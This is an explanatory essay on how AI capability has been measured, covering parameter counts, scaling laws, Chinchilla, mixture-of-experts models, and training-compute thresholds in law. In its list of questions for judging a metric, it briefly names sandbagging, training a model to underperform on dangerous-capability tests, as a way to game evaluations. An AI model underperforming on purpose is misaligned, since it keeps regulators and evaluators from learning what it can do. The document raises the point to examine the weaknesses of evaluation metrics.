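# How AI capability has been measured, and what each headline metric concealed

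## What a headline metric does and how to judge one

A headline metric is the single number that the public, companies and lawmakers use at a given time to describe how capable artificial intelligence (AI) has become. They have used several since about 2019. Each is a proxy that people rely on because they cannot measure capability or risk directly. The periods below are approximate, and they overlap because an older metric often stays in statutes and company documents after researchers have turned to another.

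| Metric | Years of prominence | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 2019–2022 | Adjustable numbers inside a model |
| Benchmark scores | 2019 onward, though individual tests come and go | Results on a fixed set of tasks |
| Training compute | 2023 onward, chiefly in law | Arithmetic operations that go into training a model |
| Dangerous-capability levels | 2023 onward | Harmful abilities that tests suggest a model has reached |
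| Task time horizon | 2025 onward | Length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% |
| Capability index | 2025 onward | One score estimated from many benchmarks |
| Speed-up of AI research | 2026 | How much faster AI research goes with AI's help |

### Inputs, performance and impact

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a very large collection of numbers arranged in a fixed pattern. The numbers are its parameters and the pattern is its architecture. Training means running large amounts of data through the model and adjusting the parameters to improve its output. A language model is trained mostly on text, by predicting the next word or piece of a word. When training ends, the developer has a file of parameters that can be used to answer questions or carry out tasks. Running the finished model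 is called inference.

Measures of input describe what went into making a model, such as its number of parameters, the money spent, or the training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used in training, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Measures of performance describe what the finished model does when tested, such as how many questions it answers correctly or whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software. Measures of impact describe what happens once people have the model, including how many use it, how many businesses depend on it, and how many incidents follow.

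Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk because the two are connected only through three imperfect correlations, and uncertainty accumulates with each one. Compute correlates with a model's loss (the error in its predictions), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Testing capabilities directly avoids the first two correlations. Counting incidents avoids all three, but is only possible after harm has happened.

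### Why lawmakers settle for a proxy

Unlike a court hearing a claim for damages, which can look at the harm and ask who caused it, preventive rules need a headline metric because somebody has to know in advance whether the duties apply. For example, if developers must protect a model's parameters from theft during training, a developer who learns this only from tests on the finished model has learned it too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, makes the same point about rules for training data, which a developer can hardly follow if it discovers after release that it was covered.

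Legislators in other fields handle this difficulty with thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets come under closer supervision, and children's products may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead. Most risks rise continuously, and a bank's risk does not jump when its assets reach $250 billion. A threshold treats risk as if it changed at one point so that people can tell whether a rule covers them.

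For AI, regulators first chose to measure training compute. A 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act set one of 10^25. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, explains why. Compute can be counted, and developers estimate it before training because they have to budget for it. Evaluating dangerous capabilities would be the obvious way to find dangerous models, but evaluators can start only after the developer has spent heavily on building one, and their methods vary.

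*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts regulators' compute thresholds with the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote, in which a described level of capability triggers stronger safeguards. Regulators usually have much less access to a model than its developer, who can test it at will.

A definition can also move with the field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system whose performance on a broad suite of benchmarks is at most a year behind the best. This avoids a fixed threshold that would become outdated, but a company starting a long training run cannot be sure whether the result will count, because that depends on what its rivals release in the meantime.

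### Four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues distinguish thresholds by whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself, or its effect downstream. They start by advising that the threshold match the purpose of the rule.

Bommasani and colleagues find developer-level thresholds, such as the number of employees, generally undesirable for AI, although such thresholds are a direct way to spare small firms, which may lack the staff to comply. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a highly influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may seem small by headcount. But a headcount threshold would cover a large manufacturer that is only trying out AI.

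Cost-level thresholds, such as training compute, are practical because fairly authoritative methods exist for counting compute, developers can estimate it before training, and data centre operators may be able to confirm it. But training compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model, and it becomes less accurate as developers find more efficient methods or move computation from training to inference. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using it alone and think it works best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply.

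A model-level threshold depends on what the model can do, such as how well it scores on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. This kind of threshold most closely matches the aim of preventing misuse, and outsiders may be able to reproduce the result. But the result is available only after development, and experts have yet to agree on which evaluations to trust. An impact-level threshold, such as the number of commercial users, addresses the risk that much of society comes to depend on one model, so that its faults spread widely. The EU already regulates the largest online platforms this way, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users. The number of users is known later than any of the other measures, and a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download may never know it.

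### How a proxy fails

Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s. Early in that decade, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target the quantity of money, because some measure of it had kept a stable relationship with incomes and prices. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart, who gives his own account in *Goodhart's law* (2018), found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target. At a conference in Sydney that year, he stated in passing the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies a paper from that conference, *Problems of Monetary Management*, as the first to refer to the law.

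The better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, is a later restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that it misses the point. Temperature is both the measure and the target for a thermostat, and it remains a good measure. Goodhart's problem came from targeting something that had only been correlated with the real goal. Davies's remedy is to target the real goal instead. Lawmakers most want to do this for AI before a model is trained, but they can't, because an untrained model has no capabilities to measure.

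Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is about people. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original: "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana that paid contractors for pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions that would be on it.

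A proxy can drift from what it stands for even if nobody deliberately games it. In an invented town, the council wants drivers of fast cars to hold a special licence. It has no test track, so it requires the licence for any car with an engine above two litres. At the time, every car that can exceed 200 kilometres an hour has an engine that large. Ten years later, engineers get twice the power out of each litre, and ordinary 1.5-litre family cars reach that speed. Nobody has tried to evade the rule, but the relationship between engine size and speed has changed.

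Now suppose that engine technology has stood still, but a manufacturer wants to sell fast cars to people without the licence. It builds a 1.99-litre engine and adds a turbocharger, a design it chose because of the rule. The council can deal with drift by revising its limit every few years, but that does little against the manufacturer, which will build its next engine just under the new limit. To stop this, the council will need inspections or a speed test.

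Real cases are harder to classify. Heim and Koessler treat more efficient training methods as natural progress, distinct from circumvention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, among the ways around a compute threshold. But a company may distil a model simply because it is cheaper, without having thought about the law, and if the model lands below the threshold, the regulator misses it whatever the company intended.

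Proxies also mislead through chance. Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy as M = G + X, where G is the true goal and X is random error. Selecting the highest values of M also tends to select lucky errors, so the model at the top of a ranking is probably less far ahead than it looks, even if nothing has drifted and nobody has cheated. For example, if G and X are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a model that scores 20 points above the mean on a test is, on average, only 10 points above it in the ability being tested.

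### Six questions for any metric

Heim and Koessler judge training compute by six features, and Bommasani and colleagues judge thresholds by when the quantity can be measured, how easily, and by whom. The questions below draw on both, but separate capability from risk and add whether a metric remains useful over time.

1. Does it follow capability? Prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, but particular abilities can arrive in jumps. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then leapt at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

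2. Does it follow risk? Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can withstand the attempt. A narrow tool can be dangerous as well. The same article describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model that its users redirected towards the most toxic molecules. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, and no measure of general ability would have singled it out.

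3. Can it be known before training? A developer chooses the number of parameters and can calculate the compute. Test results come later, and Heim and Koessler thought attempts to forecast them probably still highly unreliable in 2024.

4. Can outsiders check it? Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning: where companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not. Cloud providers bill by chip-hours, so records of compute exist. Even so, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the existing regimes had an independent technical means of verifying what developers report.

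5. Can it be gamed? A developer can choose flattering tests, or train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, a practice known as sandbagging. Training compute holds up better here, because with a given method, cutting it usually makes the model worse.

6. Does it keep its meaning over time? *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years a developer needs only a sixteenth of the compute for the same result, and a fixed threshold lets through models that it would once have caught. A metric can also lose meaning because the work moves elsewhere. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every regime it surveyed tied its duties to training compute and none to inference.

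The criteria in these questions conflict, because the quantities that developers know earliest and others can count most easily are the furthest from harm. Heim and Koessler therefore propose that crude proxies trigger duties that are easy to meet and reverse, such as notifying a regulator and running tests, and that burdensome or irreversible duties be reserved for measures that track risk more closely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues more firmly that a compute threshold should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

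When a crude number serves only as a first filter, catching a harmless model means some extra paperwork and testing. Missing a harmful model is more serious, because it never reaches the better tests that follow. To catch such models, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

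## Parameter count

Parameter count is the easiest headline metric to obtain, since anyone with the trained model's file can count the parameters. From 2019 to about 2022, companies and journalists used it as shorthand for how advanced a language model was, and OpenAI at first also used it to rank versions of a model by risk of misuse.

### Where the number comes from

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The length of the list is the model's width. Each layer consists mostly of grids of parameters. Its attention part, which draws in information from other tokens, has four grids of width × width. Its feed-forward part, which then works on each token separately, usually has one grid that expands the list to four times its length and another that shrinks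 it back, for a further 8 × width². Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, add these up:

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The formula gives about 174 billion parameters, and OpenAI reports 175 billion. Microsoft's Turing-NLG has 78 layers and a width of 4,256. The formula gives 16.95 billion parameters for it, and Microsoft announced 17 billion.

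Most of the small shortfall for GPT-3 comes from the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of their count because the trends they studied looked cleaner without it. The table is a tiny share of a large model's parameters, but in the smallest version of GPT-3, with 12 layers and a width of 768, the formula accounts for only 85 million of 125 million parameters.

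### From 1.5 billion to 1.75 trillion

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 as a model with 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam, according to its post *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Instead, it published a version with 117 million parameters, which MIT Technology Review reported as 8% of the full model. A version with 345 million followed in May. OpenAI judged its misuse risk higher than that of the smallest version but "substantially lower than that of 1.5B". The company also considered other factors, such as how soon others could replicate the work, but it released the versions in order of size. When it released the full model that November, it acknowledged that larger language models had come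 out since August.

In February 2020, Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* announcement presented the 17-billion-parameter model as "the largest model ever published". GPT-3 followed in May with ten times as many parameters. In January 2021, Google researchers described the Switch Transformer, with 1.6 trillion, and in June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence unveiled Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) reported this as a record and a sign of China's ambition to lead the world in AI. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* relays the creators' statement that Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. KDnuggets' *Five Key Facts About Wu Dao 2.0* (2021) described a race with a new milestone "every other month".

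Brown and colleagues had been more careful about GPT-3's record, comparing the model only with earlier "non-sparse" models, which use all their parameters for every token. The Switch Transformer uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the Wu Dao team built its trillion-parameter model on a similar design, so the comparison with GPT-3 was between two different quantities.

### Why size looked like capability

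Kaplan and colleagues had given developers a good reason to build larger models. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss, or prediction error. When there was plenty of training data, the loss followed a power law:

loss ≈ (8.8 × 10^13 / parameters)^0.076

Each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a cut of about 5%. Under this law, the roughly 117-fold increase in parameters from GPT-2 to GPT-3 should cut the loss by about 30%. The model's shape made little difference. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers, so parameter count alone seemed to describe a model well.

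In the same paper, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute^0.73 and the best amount of data only as compute^0.27, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model about five and a half times larger but train it on less than twice as much text.

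GPT-3 seemed to bear this out. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of different sizes, and the average score across 42 benchmarks rose with size, fastest when the prompt included a few worked examples. The researchers cautioned against treating the average as "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself", and even the largest version struggled with some reading-comprehension tests. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a widely read survey of the field, adapted their chart of the averages to show the effect of scale.

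Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their scaling laws, and they warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. Two of their equations contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, so they expected the laws to break down by that size, though the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way.

Parameter count also seemed to work because developers had largely stopped varying the amount of training text. GPT-3, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher had 175, 178 and 280 billion parameters, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly less text. Training compute grows with both parameters and tokens, so while the number of tokens stayed roughly the same, ranking models by size also ranked them by compute.

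### The Chinchilla experiment

In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested the advice on dividing compute between model size and training data. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they fixed compute at nine levels and varied model size, so larger models at each level were trained on less text. At every level, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had too little training data. The best size increased with compute in a way that implied size and data should grow about equally, each roughly as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would make both about 3.2 times larger.

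Two other methods gave similar answers. One of them fits the loss with an equation that has a separate term for each ingredient:

loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

E is the error that even an ideal model would make, because text is never fully predictable. A and B are constants. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term. If a developer keeps adding parameters without adding training text, the last term stays the same and makes up a growing share of the avoidable error.

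Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best model size for the compute that DeepMind had spent on Gopher. The estimates ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters, while Gopher had 280 billion. The team then used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the subjects and did worse in four. Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, lower than Chinchilla's. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

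Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier advice partly to how Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, and a model does best when this schedule ends with its training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so losses read from the middle of a long run made short training look worse than it was. This distorted their estimate of how much data a model needs. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

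Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs, and Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. Its larger dataset may also have contained more of the test material, so the researchers relied less on some language-modelling tests. These differences may explain some of the gap, but Chinchilla still won on most tests at equal compute with a quarter of the parameters, so parameter count could put two models in the wrong order.

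"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) estimated, by one method, that a 175-billion-parameter model needed 3.7 trillion training tokens, about twelve times what GPT-3 received. A dense trillion-parameter model was unlikely to be the best choice for a training budget below about 10^26 operations. Developers who expect many users have reason to train even smaller models, because they pay for training once but for inference every time somebody uses the model.

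### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, some or all layers have many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. For each token, a small router scores the experts, turns the scores into probabilities and sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores. The layer then adds up those experts' outputs, each weighted by the expert's probability. The other experts are not used for that token. During training, an extra penalty pushes the router to spread tokens across the experts, since otherwise a few may receive more than they can process.

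If a developer replaces one layer's feed-forward part with 128 experts of the same size, the layer's parameters grow from 12 × width² to 1,028 × width², about 86 times as many. If the router picks one expert per token, the arithmetic per token hardly changes.

In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) openly aimed "to maximize the parameter count" while holding the operations per example constant, and their abstract mentions "an outrageous number of parameters". They thought more parameters might help even without more computation, and they had evidence. After 100,000 training steps, a Switch model with the same compute per token as a small ordinary model, T5-Base, predicted text about as well as the larger T5-Large and processed nearly twice as many examples per second. The experts left idle on any given token therefore improved the model, though by far less than the total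 parameter count suggests.

All the leading open-weight language models of 2025 and 2026, whose parameters anyone can download, have this design, according to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*. Developers now usually publish both the total parameter count and the number active for any one token. The figures in the table come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), *K2-Horizon* (2026) and, for Mistral Large 4, Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026).

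| Open-weight model, 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
| K2-Horizon (largest version) | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% |

Kimi K3 has 93 layers and a width of 7,168, for which the old formula would give only 57 billion parameters. Almost all of its other parameters are in its experts. Each expert layer has 896 experts, and the router picks 16 for each token. A.X K2, part of a South Korean government project, has 256 experts, up from 192 in the previous version. The increase raised the total parameter count but left the active count at 33 billion.

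The total parameter count indicates how much memory a model needs, and the active count indicates how much arithmetic it does per token. Headlines still tend to give the total. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported the company's claim to a new size class. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) used size as a sign of national standing, much as Global Times had five years earlier.

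### The end of disclosure

Parameter counts for the leading closed models stopped being public in March 2023, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, along with its training compute, hardware and data. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

Without OpenAI's figures, outsiders could only guess at GPT-4's parameter count. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used Kaplan's scaling laws to arrive at about 17 trillion parameters. A model that size would have required about 60 times as much text as had been available for GPT-3, and the paper speculated that GPT-4 was instead closer to a mixture-of-experts model.

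### Cost, data and dangerous skills

While developers still published it, parameter count gave the public a rough idea of who had the resources to work with large models. Microsoft explained in 2020 that a model with more than 1.3 billion parameters would not fit on a single graphics processor, even one with 32 gigabytes of memory. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a workshop at which one participant compared models like GPT-3 to particle accelerators, which need many people with different kinds of expertise. Publishing a model's parameters only partly removes these barriers. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

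Critics also objected to the growing size of models. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" They criticised the money and energy that ever larger models consumed. They also argued that developers were collecting more text than anyone could document, that this text over-represented dominant views, and that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding.

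Parameter count reflected the concern about cost much better than the concern about data. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that larger datasets contain more toxic language and private information. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text, so anyone looking only at parameter count would have thought this problem was shrinking. But 25,000 samples of Chinchilla's output had an average toxicity score of 0.087, close to Gopher's 0.081, so neither model size nor the amount of training text made much difference to toxicity.

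Parameter count also made small, capable models easy to overlook. Fedus and colleagues used distillation to shrink their sparse models by up to 99% while keeping about 30% of the improvement in quality. In 2026, the largest K2-Horizon model came first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and multi-step tool use, although all but one of the models it was compared with had more active parameters. Parameter count alone would not show that it did well on these tests but was far behind the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on CritPt, a test of advanced scientific problems.

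The limits of parameter count matter most for dangerous skills. OpenAI's ranking of the GPT-2 versions by size was plausible because they belonged to one family and differed mainly in size. Such a ranking has little support when models come from different families or have had further training. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks before publishing its weights in October 2026, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported higher scores in coding and cyber defence. Mistral still described it as a trillion-parameter model, so a regulator who tracked only size would have noticed no change.

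### A billion parameters in EU law

European lawmakers nevertheless gave parameter count a small role in the AI Act. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks. Under recital 98, models with "at least a billion of parameters" should count as meeting this description if they were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning from the data itself without labels added by people. Recitals explain a law's articles and help courts interpret them, but create no duties of their own. The European Commission quotes recital 98 in its answers to questions about which models the Act covers.

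Lawmakers presented the billion-parameter figure as a sign of how general a model is, not as a measure of danger. The figure is low enough that GPT-2 passed it in 2019, when OpenAI credited the model with only "rudimentary reading comprehension". It is unclear whether GPT-2 would meet the other condition, because lawmakers put no number on "a large amount of data". The Act's stricter duties, for models that may pose systemic risk, rely on its compute threshold instead.

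## Training compute: how it is counted and why regulators chose it

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It depends on the amount of training text as well as model size, so using it avoids the mistake of comparing Chinchilla and Gopher, which DeepMind trained with the same compute, by parameter count alone. An analyst who knows a model's size and amount of training text can estimate its training compute with a single multiplication.

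### Six operations per parameter per token

For a transformer, the usual estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Kaplan et al. and Brown et al. explain where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, the model processes each token by multiplying an incoming number by each active parameter and adding the product to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. The training program then compares the model's prediction with the real text and works backwards through the layers. At each layer, it calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed, which determines how to adjust the parameters. It also calculates how the error would change if each incoming number changed, which it needs for the layer before. Each of these calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter, for a total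 of six.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Hypothetical model | 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the figures for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. The model has about a fifth as many active parameters as GPT-3, but DeepSeek trained it on 49 times as many tokens, so it took about ten times the compute. Using its total of 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and wrongly puts the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

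The hypothetical model reaches that threshold at about 17 trillion tokens, and some developers already use more. *UberWeb* (2026) lists two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on 36 trillion tokens. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens would need only 46 billion active parameters to reach 10^25. A model trained at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would need about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens.

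The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in each attention layer, which grows with the length of the passage. Kaplan and colleagues show that this work is small when the passage is much shorter than 12 times the model's width. GPT-3 trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, and 12 times its width is 147,456, so the omission was about 1%. The omission matters more for models that train on long documents. According to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), the true multiplier typically falls between 5 and 8. The formula gives 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, although both had the same compute budget, so a difference of that size between two estimates isn't good evidence that one model used more compute.

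### Estimating compute from the hardware

If a developer keeps the number of parameters or tokens secret, an outsider can start from the chips instead:

compute ≈ chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large training runs in *Estimation*, its methods page.

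OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of past training runs, used both methods to estimate the training compute of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics chips for five to six days. Each chip could perform 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second, and OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation, which gives 5.0 × 10^17 operations. Counting operations from the network's design and data gave 4.7 × 10^17. OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three.

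Estimates of training compute based on chip-hours depend heavily on the assumed utilisation, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800 chips, each capable of about 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.4 × 10^25 operations in that time. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24, so Epoch AI put utilisation at about 23%. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 30–50% utilisation would have estimated between 4.3 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^24 operations.

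The usual assumption about utilisation can also be too low. In *Thomson* (2026), developers counted the compute for their own models stage by stage and measured 85% utilisation in one long stage. Their total for the larger model was about 2.2 times what they would have calculated by assuming 30% utilisation throughout.

Estimates are much less certain when the developer discloses almost nothing. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, with 90% confidence that the true value is within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, depending on the grade. GPT-4 is in the least certain grade because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. If an estimate in that grade is 10^25, the true figure could be as low as GPT-3's or as high as 3 × 10^26.

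For some models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute similar models needed to reach those scores. It advises against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, because they already assume a relationship.

### What belongs in the total

Developers and regulators also have to decide which computation to count, and according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, they have no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. A recital of the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

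Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Heim and Koessler estimate that it usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of in 2024 was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They would leave fine-tuning out of the compute count because scaling laws are based on pre-training compute, and because other companies often fine-tune the same model many times and would have to recount each time. But they also cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

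Reinforcement learning can take a larger share of the compute. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for each token the model writes and six for learning from it. Running a fixed reference copy of the model, to keep the new version from drifting too far, adds two more.

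DeepSeek used this kind of training to turn DeepSeek-V3 into a reasoning model called R1-Zero. Epoch AI estimated that the training took 8,000 steps, each with 1,024 problems, 64 answers per problem and 4,000 tokens per answer. On those figures, the model would have written about 2 trillion tokens, and the training would have taken 6.1 × 10^23 operations, nearly a fifth of V3's pre-training. The numbers of problems per step and answers per problem are guesses based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and half as many problems would mean half the compute.

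Synthetic data is text that one model writes for training another. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the tokens takes 2 × 10^23 operations, at two per parameter per token. Training on them takes 6 × 10^22, at six per parameter per token, so a count that leaves out the writing misses more than three-quarters of the total.

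Developers also run many experiments and train some models they never release. DeepSeek left its earlier research and experiments out of the chip-hours it reported. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. Experiments usually have lower utilisation, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Counting everything would still raise the totals considerably, but the finished models would be no more capable.

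A model's compute total also depends on whether it includes the training of an older model it was built from. Suppose a developer takes a model that required 6 × 10^24 operations and trains it further with 5 × 10^24. The total exceeds 10^25 only if both stages are counted. Epoch AI includes the older model's pre-training in its total and records fine-tuning separately. It also counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although the 8-bit operation is less precise and takes fewer computing resources.

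Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of counting compute was not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold every year. That is reasonable for a model far from a threshold, but the method determines whether the law applies to a model close to one.

### How compute became a headline metric

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which analysed AlexNet and later systems, drew wide attention to training compute. OpenAI argued that AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more compute, and that compute was the easiest of these to measure. It counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the size of a data centre, because it thought this was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

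The compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, as Moore's law describes for computer chips, it would have grown only sevenfold. OpenAI attributed part of the increase to specialised hardware, but most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It concluded that work to address safety and malicious use should start immediately, and later added that governments should consider more funding for academic AI research because some of it was becoming so expensive.

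OpenAI had deliberately chosen well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time. Elsewhere in the post, it listed important results that had needed little, including the original transformer. By OpenAI's figures, training the transformer took about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

Two months later, Carey (2018) called the rate of growth astoundingly fast in *Interpreting AI compute trends* and examined what would happen if it continued. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a 2018 estimate, based on OpenAI's data, that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years. Growth slowed almost at once. GPT-3 appeared about two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero and used roughly twice as much compute, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied it several hundred times.

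In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues studied trends in a larger database of models. Heim and Koessler, who draw on this work, report that compute doubled about every two years before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, or fourfold a year. Analysts who repeated the 2018 forecast with the fuller data concluded that growth could continue for another 8 to 18 years.

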